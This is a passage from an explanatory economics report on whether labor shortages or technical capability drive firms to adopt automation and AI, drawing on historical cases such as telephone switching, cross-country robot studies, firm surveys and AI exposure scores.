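In *Labor supply and automation innovation*, Danzer, Gaessler and Feuerbaum (2024) found that regions produced fewer automation patents when their low-skilled workforce grew, and that large manufacturing firms accounted for most of the decline. A 2020 version of the paper estimated the effect at 0.05 fewer patents for each additional worker per 1,000 manual and unskilled workers. The effect was largest two years after migrants arrived and appeared only in industries with many low-skilled workers.

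This is the same mechanism as in the bracero case, but in reverse and in a modern manufacturing economy. The evidence applies best to machines that replace manual workers, such as warehouse robots, and much less to AI that writes text or code, because the German migrants mostly did not compete for that kind of work.

### Why telephone operators lasted until 1978

Employers short of workers can also be slow to automate even when a suitable machine exists. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated why the transition took almost 90 years.

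An operator connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and the work became harder as the network grew. With Q telephones, the number of possible connections is

Q × (Q − 1) / 2

which is about 2 million for a town with 2,000 telephones and more than 1 billion for a city with 45,000. AT&T therefore needed operators faster than it gained customers, and by the 1920s they were over half of its workforce. It hired mostly young women, and one writer warned in 1930 that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. Company records give a shortage of operators and their rising wages as reasons to automate.

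Technical capability explains part of the early delay. AT&T's trials of automatic switches in the early 1900s showed no real savings over operators and no better service. By 1917 the switches had improved enough for the company to recommend them for large cities, and its engineers expected them to cut the number of operators needed by 70% to 80%. But only 32% of AT&T's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last 40% took almost four more decades.

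Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to the many other activities that depended on operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped customers who didn't know a number. Automatic switching required new telephones, new directories, rewired exchanges and customers willing to dial. It also required new telephone numbers, because callers had been giving the operator an exchange by name. AT&T solved this by putting letters on the dial so callers could enter the start of the name.

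Their model shows why a company might reject a machine that works. An activity such as billing costs

- 1 − β if people do both the activity and the switching
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of doing both the same way. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the company's costs are 0.80 with neither task automated, 0.85 with only the switching automated, and 0.50 with both automated. Automating the switching alone would raise costs, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Automating both would cut costs by more than a third, but the company would have to pay for changing every activity at once.

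Market size explains most of the later delay. Switches saved far more money in cities than in small towns because the number of connections grows much faster than the number of customers. By 1940, AT&T and other telephone companies had at least partly automated service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the smaller ones.

Labor scarcity did not predict which cities automated their telephone exchanges first. Cities where a larger share of young women had jobs, a sign that operators would be harder to hire, were no more likely to automate after controlling for population. This measure of scarcity is imperfect because a city with many employed women can still have others looking for work. Operators' share of young women's jobs was also growing quickly in the years before a city switched, so AT&T's own demand may have created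 a shortage that the general employment rate doesn't show. AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly could also have slowed automation, but regulation let it use new equipment to justify higher rates. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years to go from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one.

The labor shortage did not protect existing telephone operators when their cities automated. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that ten years after the switch to dial service, these operators were more likely to be in lower-paying work or out of work. Young women who entered the labor market after the switch found other jobs, many of them clerical.

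The delay at AT&T suggests that employers may not deploy an AI system soon after it becomes capable. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI spread relatively quickly to uses that fit into existing work, such as detecting financial fraud, and more slowly to complex ones, such as drug discovery. Unlike the telephone switch, a general AI system can take over several connected tasks at once. A system that can also write the bill and answer the customer's question loses less of β than one that only connects the call. This helps most in office work, where the connected tasks are mostly text. It helps less where the next task is physical or the law requires a person to do it. In those cases, employers may keep their workers, and their vacancies, long after the system works.

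## Studies of countries and firms, and the reasons managers give

The tomato harvester and the telephone switch each involved one kind of worker and one kind of machine. Economists have also compared dozens of countries and thousands of firms, and most of these comparisons find that employers who are short of labor automate more. A few of the comparisons cover AI. Yet when researchers ask managers why they automate, few mention jobs they can't fill.

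### Aging and industrial robots

Factory work depends on strength and dexterity, and people tend to leave it as they get older. In American census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers falls sharply after about age 50 or 55. An aging country therefore runs short of factory workers even if its population stays the same size. Acemoglu and Restrepo used aging to measure labor scarcity instead of wages or vacancies, which automation can change.

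Acemoglu and Restrepo measure aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. A country with 30 older people per 100 younger ones in 1990 and 50 per 100 in 2025 has aged by 20 percentage points. They used United Nations forecasts for 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a manufacturer that buys one in 2013 has to consider whom it will be able to hire in 2025.

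They then compared aging with the growth in industrial robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. In the 30 countries that were aging faster, the average number of robots per 1,000 industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05. In the other 30 it rose from 0.40 to 1.90. Japan is missing from this comparison because the way it counted robots changed in 2000. The basic estimate is

yearly rise in robots per 1,000 workers = β × aging + effects of income, population, schooling, initial age structure and region

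β is about 0.73, so a country that aged by 10 points more than another added 0.073 more robots per 1,000 workers each year, or about 1.5 over the 21 years.

This could be misleading if automation also affects aging. For example, young workers may emigrate if robots have taken the jobs they would have had. Researchers can deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause (here, aging) and affects the outcome (here, robot adoption) only through that cause. They then use only the part of the cause that the instrument predicts. San used crops' distance from the Mexican border as an instrument.

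Acemoglu and Restrepo's instruments are the birthrates in each five-year period from 1950 to 1984. A country with many births in the 1950s and few in the 1970s had many older people and few middle-aged ones in the 2010s, and parents in the 1950s weren't planning for robots. With a single instrument, the estimate is a simple division:

effect of aging = (difference in robots linked to birthrates) ÷ (difference in aging linked to birthrates)

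If countries where births fell steeply aged by 20 points more than other countries and installed 3 more robots per 1,000 workers, the estimated effect would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 robots per 1,000 workers for each point of aging.

With the actual birthrates, β is 0.78, slightly higher than in the simple comparison. At that value, ten more points of aging lead to about 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the period. The instruments predict aging less well among the 31 richer countries in the OECD, so the estimate for them is less certain. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found a clear effect in that group when they used only the fall in birthrates between 1960 and 1980, which predicts aging better there. Aging between 1950 and 1990 doesn't predict robot adoption after 1993. If some lasting national trait, such as a talent for engineering, had caused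 both aging and automation, earlier aging would probably have predicted robot adoption too.

Differences in aging account for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries, or 30% after allowing for differences between world regions. Germany aged by roughly 20 points more than the United States, which explains about half of the difference in their robot adoption.

Technical capability can't explain much of that difference, because German and American factories can buy the same robots. Germany and Japan made over 80% of the robots installed worldwide in 2017, and their aging workforces may be part of the reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that a 20-point increase in aging doubles a country's robot exports relative to its other exports of equipment and parts, and raises its share of robotics patents by about 24%. A labor shortage in one country can thus improve the machines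 available in countries without a shortage.

The pattern also appears within the United States, where Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots, in 722 local labor markets. Using birthrates as instruments, they found that a 10-point increase in aging made an area 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an integrator, compared with an average of 20%. Without the instruments, the estimate is only about 1.5 points. Americans move between regions much more than people move between countries, so an area's age structure depends heavily on its job market. Young people leave areas without industry, so those areas have older populations and few robots, which hides the effect of labor scarcity in the estimate without instruments.

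### Which industries responded most

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether every industry short of middle-aged workers responds to aging in the same way, as it would if labor scarcity alone explained adoption. They used data on yearly robot installations in 19 industries across 58 countries. For each industry, they recorded how much it relied on middle-aged workers and used an index of the share of its working hours spent on tasks that industrial robots can do.

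A 10-point increase in aging raised yearly installations by 0.25 robots per 1,000 workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, but by only 0.05 in textiles, which don't. Aging also had a larger effect in industries where robots could do more of the work. The effect was about 0.2 robots per 1,000 workers a year larger in metal products than in agriculture, so reliance on middle-aged workers and the share of work robots could do changed the response by similar amounts.

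The result for technical capability is more robust than the result for labor scarcity. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis for 24 countries with better employment figures, using birthrates as instruments and controlling for the robots each industry already had. Aging still had a clearly larger effect in industries with easily automated work, but its additional effect in industries that rely on middle-aged workers was no longer distinguishable from zero.

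More schooling and more employment among women should also make factory workers scarce, since educated workers and women are less likely to take factory jobs. Rising education is associated with more robots in the OECD countries, though it explains less of the variation than aging does. Women's employment shows no consistent link. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no instrument for either, and women's employment may be higher where service jobs are replacing manufacturing, which would hide any effect on robots.

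Aging had no effect on the adoption of computers. Countries that aged faster imported more numerically controlled machines and automatic welding machines, relative to their other imports of equipment and parts, but not more computers, manual machine tools or vending machines. Nor did their inventors have a larger share of computer patents. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain that computers often help workers with tasks they already do, while robots take over tasks. By that reasoning, an aging workforce should encourage driverless trucks more than chatbots, because most firms that use AI use it to help workers. But the study can't test this for AI, because its data on robots end in 2014 and its data on trade and patents about a year later.

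### German firms with unfilled jobs

Carioli and colleagues studied AI directly, in 2,973 German firms. Of the 1,095 that had trouble filling jobs in 2017, 4.2% had started using AI by the 2019 survey, compared with 2.1% of the 1,878 that had no trouble. Only 86 firms had started using AI, about 46 in the first group and 40 in the second. If ten of the 46 had not, the first rate would have been 3.3%.

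Some of the difference is due to size, because larger firms adopt AI more often and the typical firm with hiring trouble had about 39 employees, compared with about 19 for the typical firm without it. Carioli and colleagues therefore controlled for size, age, research spending, the share of graduates, recent purchases of new production technology, and sector. They estimate that an average-sized firm with no unfilled jobs had a 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five jobs it couldn't fill raised that chance by 2.2 percentage points, while five more employees raised it by 0.2 points.

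Adopting AI can create vacancies, because a firm that introduces it needs specialists. An ambitious firm may also expand and invest in AI at the same time, without either causing the other. To account for both possibilities, Carioli and colleagues used two instruments: the number of people working for bankrupt firms in the same district, who become available to other employers, and the average number of vacancies in the same district and narrow line of business. With these instruments, the estimated effect of a shortage doubled.

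This estimate is weaker than it looks, because it relies almost entirely on neighboring vacancies. A 10% increase in those vacancies predicts roughly 6% more unfilled jobs at the firm, while 10% more workers at bankrupt firms predicts only about 0.2% fewer. Neighboring vacancies are also a questionable instrument, because when an industry is booming in a district, its firms have both more vacancies and more money to spend on AI. They may also be recruiting because the whole industry is going digital. Carioli and colleagues found no conflict between the results from their two instruments, but an instrument as weak as bankruptcies would rarely reveal one.

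The link between unfilled jobs and AI adoption is concentrated in firms that were looking for graduates, especially in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Among firms with no graduate vacancies, those with more unfilled jobs did not use more AI. Among firms with graduate vacancies, the link was positive, but the combined effect on adoption narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

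Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms use AI to do some of the work of the experts they can't find. But a firm may advertise for data scientists or software engineers because it plans to use AI. Measuring vacancies in 2017 and adoption afterward doesn't rule this out, because firms usually recruit the specialists before they deploy the system. The comparison by type of vacancy also doesn't use the instruments.

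For this reason, the study gives little support to the idea that a shortage of drivers or care aides leads firms to adopt AI. The survey covers manufacturing, utilities and business services. About 7% of the firms are in transport and logistics, and none are in health or social care.

The link seems to have lasted. Carioli and colleagues added surveys from 2021, 2023 and 2025, which cover the years when chatbots became common. Firms that had reported any hiring trouble in 2017 were about 4 percentage points more likely to report using AI in these later surveys, even after the researchers left out firms that had adopted it by 2019. Whether a firm had any trouble mattered more than how many jobs it couldn't fill. But the shortage data were up to seven years old by then, so the link may partly reflect lasting differences between the firms.

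### American firms and their investors

Managers of large American companies often mention staffing in quarterly earnings calls with investors. Harford, He and Qiu (2026) analyzed 119,004 of these calls by 4,261 companies from 2005 to 2021 in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*. They trained a language model to recognize sentences about labor shortages, including ones without obvious keywords, such as a remark about an intense hiring environment. The model classified 95% of sentences correctly. They measured a company's exposure to labor shortages as the share of such sentences in its calls over a year.

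The measure seems to capture real shortages. It is higher in construction and transportation than in most other industries, and it predicts faster growth in staff costs per employee. It also rose after the 2017 changes to US immigration policy and the extra unemployment benefits of 2020, both of which reduced the supply of workers.

Companies with more exposure spent more on equipment and research the following year and employed fewer people per million dollars of assets. Over three years, they obtained more patents for production processes, with no clear increase in other patents. This fits Acemoglu's condition, as San's harvester patents did. The same companies increased their investment in AI staff and produced more AI patents.

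Companies with more power over wages responded by raising pay less and relying more on new processes, as Leduc and Liu's model would suggest. Those with limited access to finance raised wages more and invested less in labor-saving technology. French spinners faced the same financial constraint with the spinning jenny. If it also limits small trucking companies and nursing homes, many of which have little money to invest, the employers with the worst shortages may be among the last to buy AI.

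Managers choose what to mention in an earnings call, and one with poor results might blame a labor shortage. However, the share prices of companies that talked more about shortages fell relative to others around the calls, which discourages managers from inventing a shortage. A company that hires AI specialists has not necessarily deployed AI, and it may complain of a shortage because those specialists are hard to find. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI much easier to use.

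### Size, digital systems and skills in Denmark

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) explains adoption among Danish firms without using labor scarcity. It combines about 4,000 survey responses from 2023 and 2024 with government records on each firm's finances and employees in 2022. About 31% of firms used at least one of four established kinds of AI: machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. In the 2024 survey, about half used generative AI.

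The strongest predictors of AI use were digital systems and firm size. Pulito and colleagues scored each firm from 0 to 18 by how much of its information it stored digitally. A firm one standard deviation (nearly 5 points) above the average was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use established AI. A firm with 10% more employees was about half a percentage point more likely to use it. Firms that relied on cloud services and firms with more university graduates were also more likely to adopt it. Output per worker made little difference once these characteristics were taken into account.

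Among otherwise similar Danish firms, the share of workers over 55 had no consistent effect on AI adoption either. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging encourages the adoption of robots but not computers.

The study is only indirect evidence against labor scarcity as an explanation, because Pulito and colleagues had no measure of unfilled jobs. Adopting AI may also have raised a firm's digital score, since data on both came from the same survey and some cloud services come with AI built in.

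The Danish result that firms with more skilled staff adopt AI and the German result that firms short of skilled staff adopt it can both be true. A firm with 20 engineers that wants 25 is short of engineers but has staff who can install an AI system. A firm with no engineers may have five vacancies for drivers and nobody who can run AI. A study that counts only vacancies would treat the two firms as equally short of workers, although only the first is likely to adopt AI.

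### Why managers say they automate

The US Federal Reserve asked managers why they were automating in several surveys in 2024. Two were rounds of the CFO Survey of financial executives, which the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta run with Duke University. *The Impact of Automation on Firm Performance and Expectations* (Meyer and Weitz, 2024) covers the round from early 2024, and the Richmond Fed's *U.S. Companies Ramp Up Automation and AI as Inflation Persists* (2024) covers the one from June.

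The Richmond Fed also surveyed businesses in its district, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. Corcoran and Waddell (2024) describe the results in *Automation and AI*, and Tech.co's *Nearly Half of US Firms Hope to Reduce Staff By Using AI* gives more of the percentages. Although the Tech.co headline mentions only AI, the survey asked about automation in general, and managers could give several reasons.

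| Survey | Most common reason | Reasons related to workers |
|---|---|---|
| CFO Survey, early 2024 (Meyer and Weitz) | Cost savings, over 85% | Skills gap, less than 60% |
| CFO Survey, June 2024 (Richmond Fed) | Product quality, 58% | Lower labor costs, 47%; substituting for workers, 33% |
| Richmond district, automation since 2022 (Corcoran and Waddell; Tech.co) | Better business processes, 85% | Fewer staff or lower labor costs, 45% |
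| Richmond district, plans for the next two years (Tech.co) | Better business processes, 75% | Fewer staff or lower labor costs, 46%; hard-to-find positions, 19% |

Only 19% of firms surveyed in the Richmond district planned to automate work that was hard to hire for. Corcoran and Waddell had often heard managers give the tight labor market as a reason to automate, but the survey did not support this.

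Firms' actions suggest a larger role for scarcity. Meyer and Weitz found that firms whose wage bills grew faster in 2023 were more likely to have automated that year. This doesn't prove that the firms faced wage pressure, because a wage bill also grows when a firm hires more people. Nearly 40% of the firms that automated also left jobs unfilled, laid off staff or slowed their hiring because of the automation. Since automation can lead firms to leave jobs unfilled, finding vacancies and technology together doesn't prove that scarcity led to adoption either.

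By 2026, surveys covered AI specifically. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that firms in its district use AI to boost efficiency and expand capacity. Firms expanding capacity could be coping with too few staff or just growing.

The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports the reasons firms gave in August 2026 for not using AI. About half of the firms without AI said it didn't suit their kind of work, and about a quarter said it wasn't yet good enough to help them. More than a third worried about privacy and security, and a similar share about accuracy. Cost was among the least common reasons. These answers mostly concern technical capability, which supports the view that firms don't consider AI until it can do their work.

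About a third of the firms without AI said they lacked staff with the skills to use it, so for them labor scarcity is an obstacle to adoption. In the Danish survey, firms' main concerns about AI were legal issues (45%) and inadequate infrastructure (40%), ahead of the cost of buying it (29%).

### An experiment on AI and junior staff

Surveys can't easily separate the effects of capability and scarcity, because managers who have trouble hiring differ from other managers in many ways. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, partly addressed this problem by running an experiment within a survey of 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. About half were in manufacturing, and the rest were in the information economy, which includes software companies and tax consultants.

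Rost and Stephany had each manager read that the firm needed long-term extra capacity for work that junior employees usually do. They randomly assigned managers to read either that the work consisted of standardized tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine customer questions, or that it required judgment and knowledge of the context, as in preparing recommendations for individual clients. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

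The average rating for standardized work was 3.2. It was about 0.54 points lower for complex work, after controlling for the firm's characteristics and experience with AI. Managers also considered it more important for a person to check the AI's output when the work was complex, but only by 0.15 points, because the average rating for standardized work was already 4.3. The two groups differed only in the description they read, so the complexity of the work must have caused these differences. Complexity is a reasonable stand-in for capability, since managers probably trust AI less with work that is harder to specify and check.

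Rost and Stephany also asked how hard it was to recruit junior staff, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each point of difficulty in finding people with vocational training was associated with a rating 0.07 points higher, and each point for university graduates with a rating 0.05 points lower. Neither result is statistically significant. Even if the figure for vocational staff is correct, going from no difficulty to great difficulty would raise the rating by only 0.26 points, about half the effect of complexity. Experience with AI was a much better predictor. Managers who used AI at least several times a week gave ratings 0.39 points higher than other managers, and each additional type of AI that the firm used added 0.26 points.

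This is the most direct evidence that managers care more about capability than about scarcity, but the scenario compares AI with hiring a junior employee and leaves out whether anyone would apply. An employer with a real shortage would compare AI with an empty post. Rost and Stephany could have tested whether this matters by telling some managers that the job had been open for six months. They note that the managers were answering a hypothetical question, and that a real decision would also depend on wages, regulation and the cost of the system.

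Most of the same managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31% expected to hire fewer junior employees and only 5.5% expected to hire more. Among firms that had falling revenue and thought it would fall further, 42% expected to hire fewer. These firms were probably not short of workers, but they may adopt AI anyway to get by with fewer people when business is poor.

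### Why stated reasons and behavior differ

Labor scarcity often affects a firm through its costs. A home care agency that has raised pay twice in a year to keep its aides may buy scheduling software so that each aide can visit more clients. Its manager would probably say the reason was lower labor costs, not hard-to-fill jobs, because the jobs are filled. Managers' answers also depend on the options they are given. In the two CFO surveys, held three months apart, over 85% named cost savings in one and 47% named lower labor costs in the other. Few firms can have changed their motives in that time, so the difference probably comes mostly from the wording.

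Labor scarcity could also double the rate of adoption among the firms it affects and still rank low in a survey of all firms. In the German study, about 46 firms with hiring trouble adopted AI. If they had adopted at the same rate as the other firms, about 23 would have done so. Even if hiring trouble caused the entire difference, it would explain only about a quarter of all 86 adopters. That share is not far from the 19% of firms in the Richmond district that mentioned hard-to-find positions, although the surveys differ in country, year and technology.

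Managers may also not know, or not want to say, why they adopted AI when they did. If two people quit and a firm buys a system in 2026 that it would otherwise have bought in 2028, the manager can still truthfully say that the firm bought it to improve its processes. Other managers may cite quality to avoid worrying their staff, or shortages because that sounds better than layoffs. Answers also depend on who gives them, since a financial executive sees the wage bill every month but may never see a list of unfilled shifts.

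Managers' stated reasons are more useful for learning why firms have not adopted AI than why they have. A manager who has looked at a system and rejected it usually knows whether the problem was its accuracy, the law or a lack of people to run it. Small changes in cost or staffing that speed up adoption are harder for managers to notice, but comparisons between firms can detect them even when managers don't mention them.

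## How well measures of AI capability predict where AI is used

Comparing firms within a sector reveals little about the effect of technical capability, because what AI can do varies much more between occupations and between sectors. Economists estimate these differences with exposure scores, which they can now check against surveys of actual use.

### Building an exposure score

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored nearly all American occupations. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,281 tasks across almost 900 occupations. A language model split each task into about five smaller subtasks and estimated how much of the task's time each one takes. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then answered three questions about each subtask:

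- How much of the time spent on it could AI save?
- Could AI complete it to a professional standard without a person?
- Does a person keep an advantage, because it requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment?

One of a tax preparer's tasks is to prepare tax returns. The table shows how the scoring works, with invented ratings.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | AI could do it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
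|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 25% | 60% | No | No |
| Compute taxable income | 15% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Enter the data | 20% | 90% | Yes | No |
| Review the return | 15% | 40% | No | Yes |
| Talk to the client | 20% | 20% | No | Yes |
| Authorize the return | 5% | 0% | No | Yes |

Weighted by time, AI could save 55% of the work and do 35% of it alone. People keep an advantage in 40% of it, which leaves 60% where they don't. The task's score is the average of the three figures:

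(55 + 35 + 60) / 3 = 50

The score for the whole occupation is an average over its tasks, in which each task counts in proportion to the share of workers who do it. If 90% of tax preparers prepare returns and 60% do a second task that scores 25, the occupation scores

(0.9 × 50 + 0.6 × 25) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 40

Dominski and colleagues calculated the scores for four stages of technology: machine learning from before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), and agents (which carry out a series of actions). The average occupation scored 12, 27, 36 and 45, respectively. From the first stage to the last, computer programmers gained 65 points and dishwashers gained 9.

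The three models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, although some gave higher scores than others. Their agreement doesn't prove the order is right, because the models may make the same mistakes. The scores also measure more than technical capability. For the first two questions, each model answered once for the technology alone and once allowing for cost, regulation and how firms are organized, and the researchers used the more cautious answer.

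### Exposure and use in 141 American occupations

Dominski and colleagues compared their scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asked workers between August 2025 and May 2026 whether they used generative AI in their jobs. The comparison covers the 141 occupations that had a score and at least 20 respondents. The share of workers using generative AI averaged 45% across occupations and ranged from 5% to 87%.

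The table gives the correlation between each score and the share of workers who use AI. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in use that the score accounts for.

| Score | Correlation with AI use |
|---|---|
| Level, machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Level, chatbots | 0.40 |
| Level, reasoning models | 0.57 |
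| Level, agents | 0.57 |
| Change, from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Change, from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Older score by Eloundou and colleagues | 0.73 |
| Older score by Felten and colleagues | 0.70 |

The change in an occupation's score since before generative AI predicts use better than the score's level, which includes what older technology could already do. Suppose two occupations both score 45 for agents, but one scored 25 before generative AI and the other scored 5. Generative AI added 20 points to the first and 40 to the second, so workers in the second have more reason to use it.

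The newer method, from Dominski and colleagues, predicts AI use only slightly better than the older scores from Felten and colleagues. Prediction was also harder for the older scores, because they were published in 2023, before most of the adoption they predict. The language models that rated tasks for Dominski and colleagues may have learned from their training data which occupations were already using AI.

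A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation between occupations. Some of the rest is sampling error, since an occupation with 20 respondents and a 43% adoption rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Some may also reflect real differences between occupations. Scores for software developers and web developers rose by almost the same amount (57 and 56 points), but 79% of software developers used generative AI, compared with 43% of web developers. Dining room attendants, bartenders' helpers and similar workers had the smallest rise in scores, and 35% of them used it.

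Worker surveys also favor the capability explanation. Workers can use a chatbot without asking anyone to buy it, and they usually do so to save time, whether or not their employer has vacancies. Labor scarcity should matter more for systems that employers choose and pay for.

### European workplaces

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, ran a similar test on a face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when 12% of the workers used AI in their jobs. Among the fifth of workers in the least exposed occupations, 1.5% used it, compared with nearly a quarter of the most exposed fifth.

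About half of the relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its adoption rate comes from differences between workers and workplaces. Among workers of similar age and sex in the same country, adoption was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations one standard deviation more exposed. The difference fell to 6.6 points after Henseke controlled for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points after controlling for industry, workplace size and type of employment.

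The relationship between exposure and use was also stronger in some countries than in others. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. The relationship was strongest in countries where many people use a computer for almost all of their working day. Among countries with similar computer use, it was stronger where more workers received training, while output per worker made no difference. These results agree with the Danish finding that firms with better digital systems are more likely to use AI.

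A score built for American jobs can also overstate what AI can do elsewhere. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether firms could feasibly automate each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. In low-income countries, 43% of all tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 7% in high-income countries. Adding AI exposure scores that accounted for local conditions improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries.

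### Work that people hand over to agents

Setting up an AI agent takes more commitment than using a chatbot once, because someone has to write down the goal, the steps and the tools the agent needs. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) used these instructions to measure which work people hand over to AI.

Researchers collected about 888,000 agent instruction files that users had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They then measured how similar in meaning each file's description was to about 18,000 O\*NET tasks. An occupation scores high on their index if its tasks resemble what people have built agents to do. Computer programmers ranked first and oral surgeons last.

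The index had a rank correlation of 0.56 with a measure of which tasks AI could learn, 0.47 with a measure of which tasks existing tools could speed up, and 0.26 with actual use of Anthropic's Claude models. The second measure, called availability, accounted for 44% of the differences in the index between occupations, while wages and required education together accounted for 35%. Lee and colleagues conclude that people build agents only where the technology can do the work reliably, while chatbots are so cheap to try that their use spreads more widely.

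Capability didn't fully explain where AI is used. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree, a doubling of pay was associated with an index about 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0.04 to 0.19. Among those that require a master's degree or more, it was associated with an index about 0.013 lower. From this, Lee and colleagues argue that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing it.

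That conclusion applies only to the best-paid graduate occupations, and even there it is open to doubt. Oral surgeons, podiatrists, dermatologists and dentists are among the 20 lowest-scoring occupations. They work with their hands, so it isn't surprising that few people have built agents for their tasks. The analysis controls for what AI tools can do, but probably not perfectly. Lee and colleagues suggest that well-paid professionals may be unable to specify their work in advance, or may prefer not to. If better agents close the gap, inability is the more likely explanation.

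The index also measures similarity in wording rather than use within an occupation. Industrial production managers rank seventh, ahead of database administrators, though probably few production managers have published agents on GitHub. Lee and colleagues treat the index as a sign of what early adopters are doing.

### What models could do and what people use them for

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured the gap between possible and actual AI use in a 2026 labor market report. In computer and mathematical jobs, the occupations that use AI most, they estimated that language models could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use of Claude covered only 33%. The 33% figure leaves out other companies' models, so it understates how much people use AI.

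The gap between AI capability and use is wider still in most other occupations. In the data Lee and colleagues compared, AI tools could at least halve the time it takes to do about half of the tasks in the typical occupation, but recorded use of Claude in that occupation was close to zero.

One reason measures of AI capability predict use imperfectly is that AI can speed up a task without doing it well enough. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) summarizes a study by Mertens and colleagues in which experienced workers judged the output of 41 language models released from 2023 to 2025. AI could save time on 85% of legal tasks, one of the highest shares of any field, but only about 50% of its answers were acceptable, the lowest share. Multiplying the two suggests that the models could complete about 42% of legal tasks without edits, compared with 52% of computer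 and mathematical tasks and 12% of construction tasks. About 70% of newer models' answers were acceptable in late 2025, compared with 60% for the whole group.

Exposure scores can also mispredict where AI is used because they leave out cost. In 2024, Svanberg and colleagues found that only a minority of the tasks exposed to computer vision, which is AI that interprets images, were worth automating at the costs of the time. Suppose checking products for defects takes 5% of the time of workers who earn $50,000 a year. The checks cost $2,500 a year per worker, so a vision system that costs $60,000 a year pays for itself only if it does the checking for at least 24 workers. An exposure score would be the same for a factory with 10 workers and one with 1,000.

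This cost problem is smaller for chatbots. A vision system usually has to suit one factory's products and cameras, while a language model can serve millions of customers with little adjustment. A small firm can therefore use a chatbot for a task that takes an hour a week, but might never recover the cost of a custom system for it.

### Exposure to robots

Most AI exposure scores leave out physical work, because they measure what software can do with text, images and data. To cover it, Sartor and colleagues identified 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that closely match what robots are meant to do.

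Heavy-truck drivers ranked seventh of 774 occupations in exposure to robotics, and trucking ranked second of 250 industries, behind logging. Sartor and colleagues grouped occupations into 22 job families and compared their exposure to robotics with their exposure to language models. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.93. On a scale where the average occupation scores about 0, transportation and moving jobs scored 1.01 for robotics and −0.73 for language models, while computer and mathematical jobs scored −1.11 and 1.45. Healthcare practitioners, who include nurses and doctors, were near the average on both, at 0.06 and 0.12.

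The robotics score is a poor guide to when robots will arrive. Sartor and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on what robots could affect, because it doesn't account for whether current robots work, what they cost or whether the law allows them. Airline pilots rank fourteenth, for example, but robots are unlikely to replace them soon. There is some evidence that physical exposure predicts differences in robot use between countries. Garg and colleagues found that countries whose manufacturing tasks were more suited to physical automation had more industrial robots.

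### AI use by sector

The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. In the survey that ended on May 3, 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers and broadcasters, said they did. The figure was 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 19.8% across all sectors. The order was similar in 2023, when the survey used an older, narrower question. The Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) put the rate at 13.8% in information and 1.2% in hotels and restaurants.

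AI use has grown since May. In the Census survey covering the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of all firms and 25.3% of those in health care and social assistance used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the data. The health sector's lead over other firms has been shrinking.

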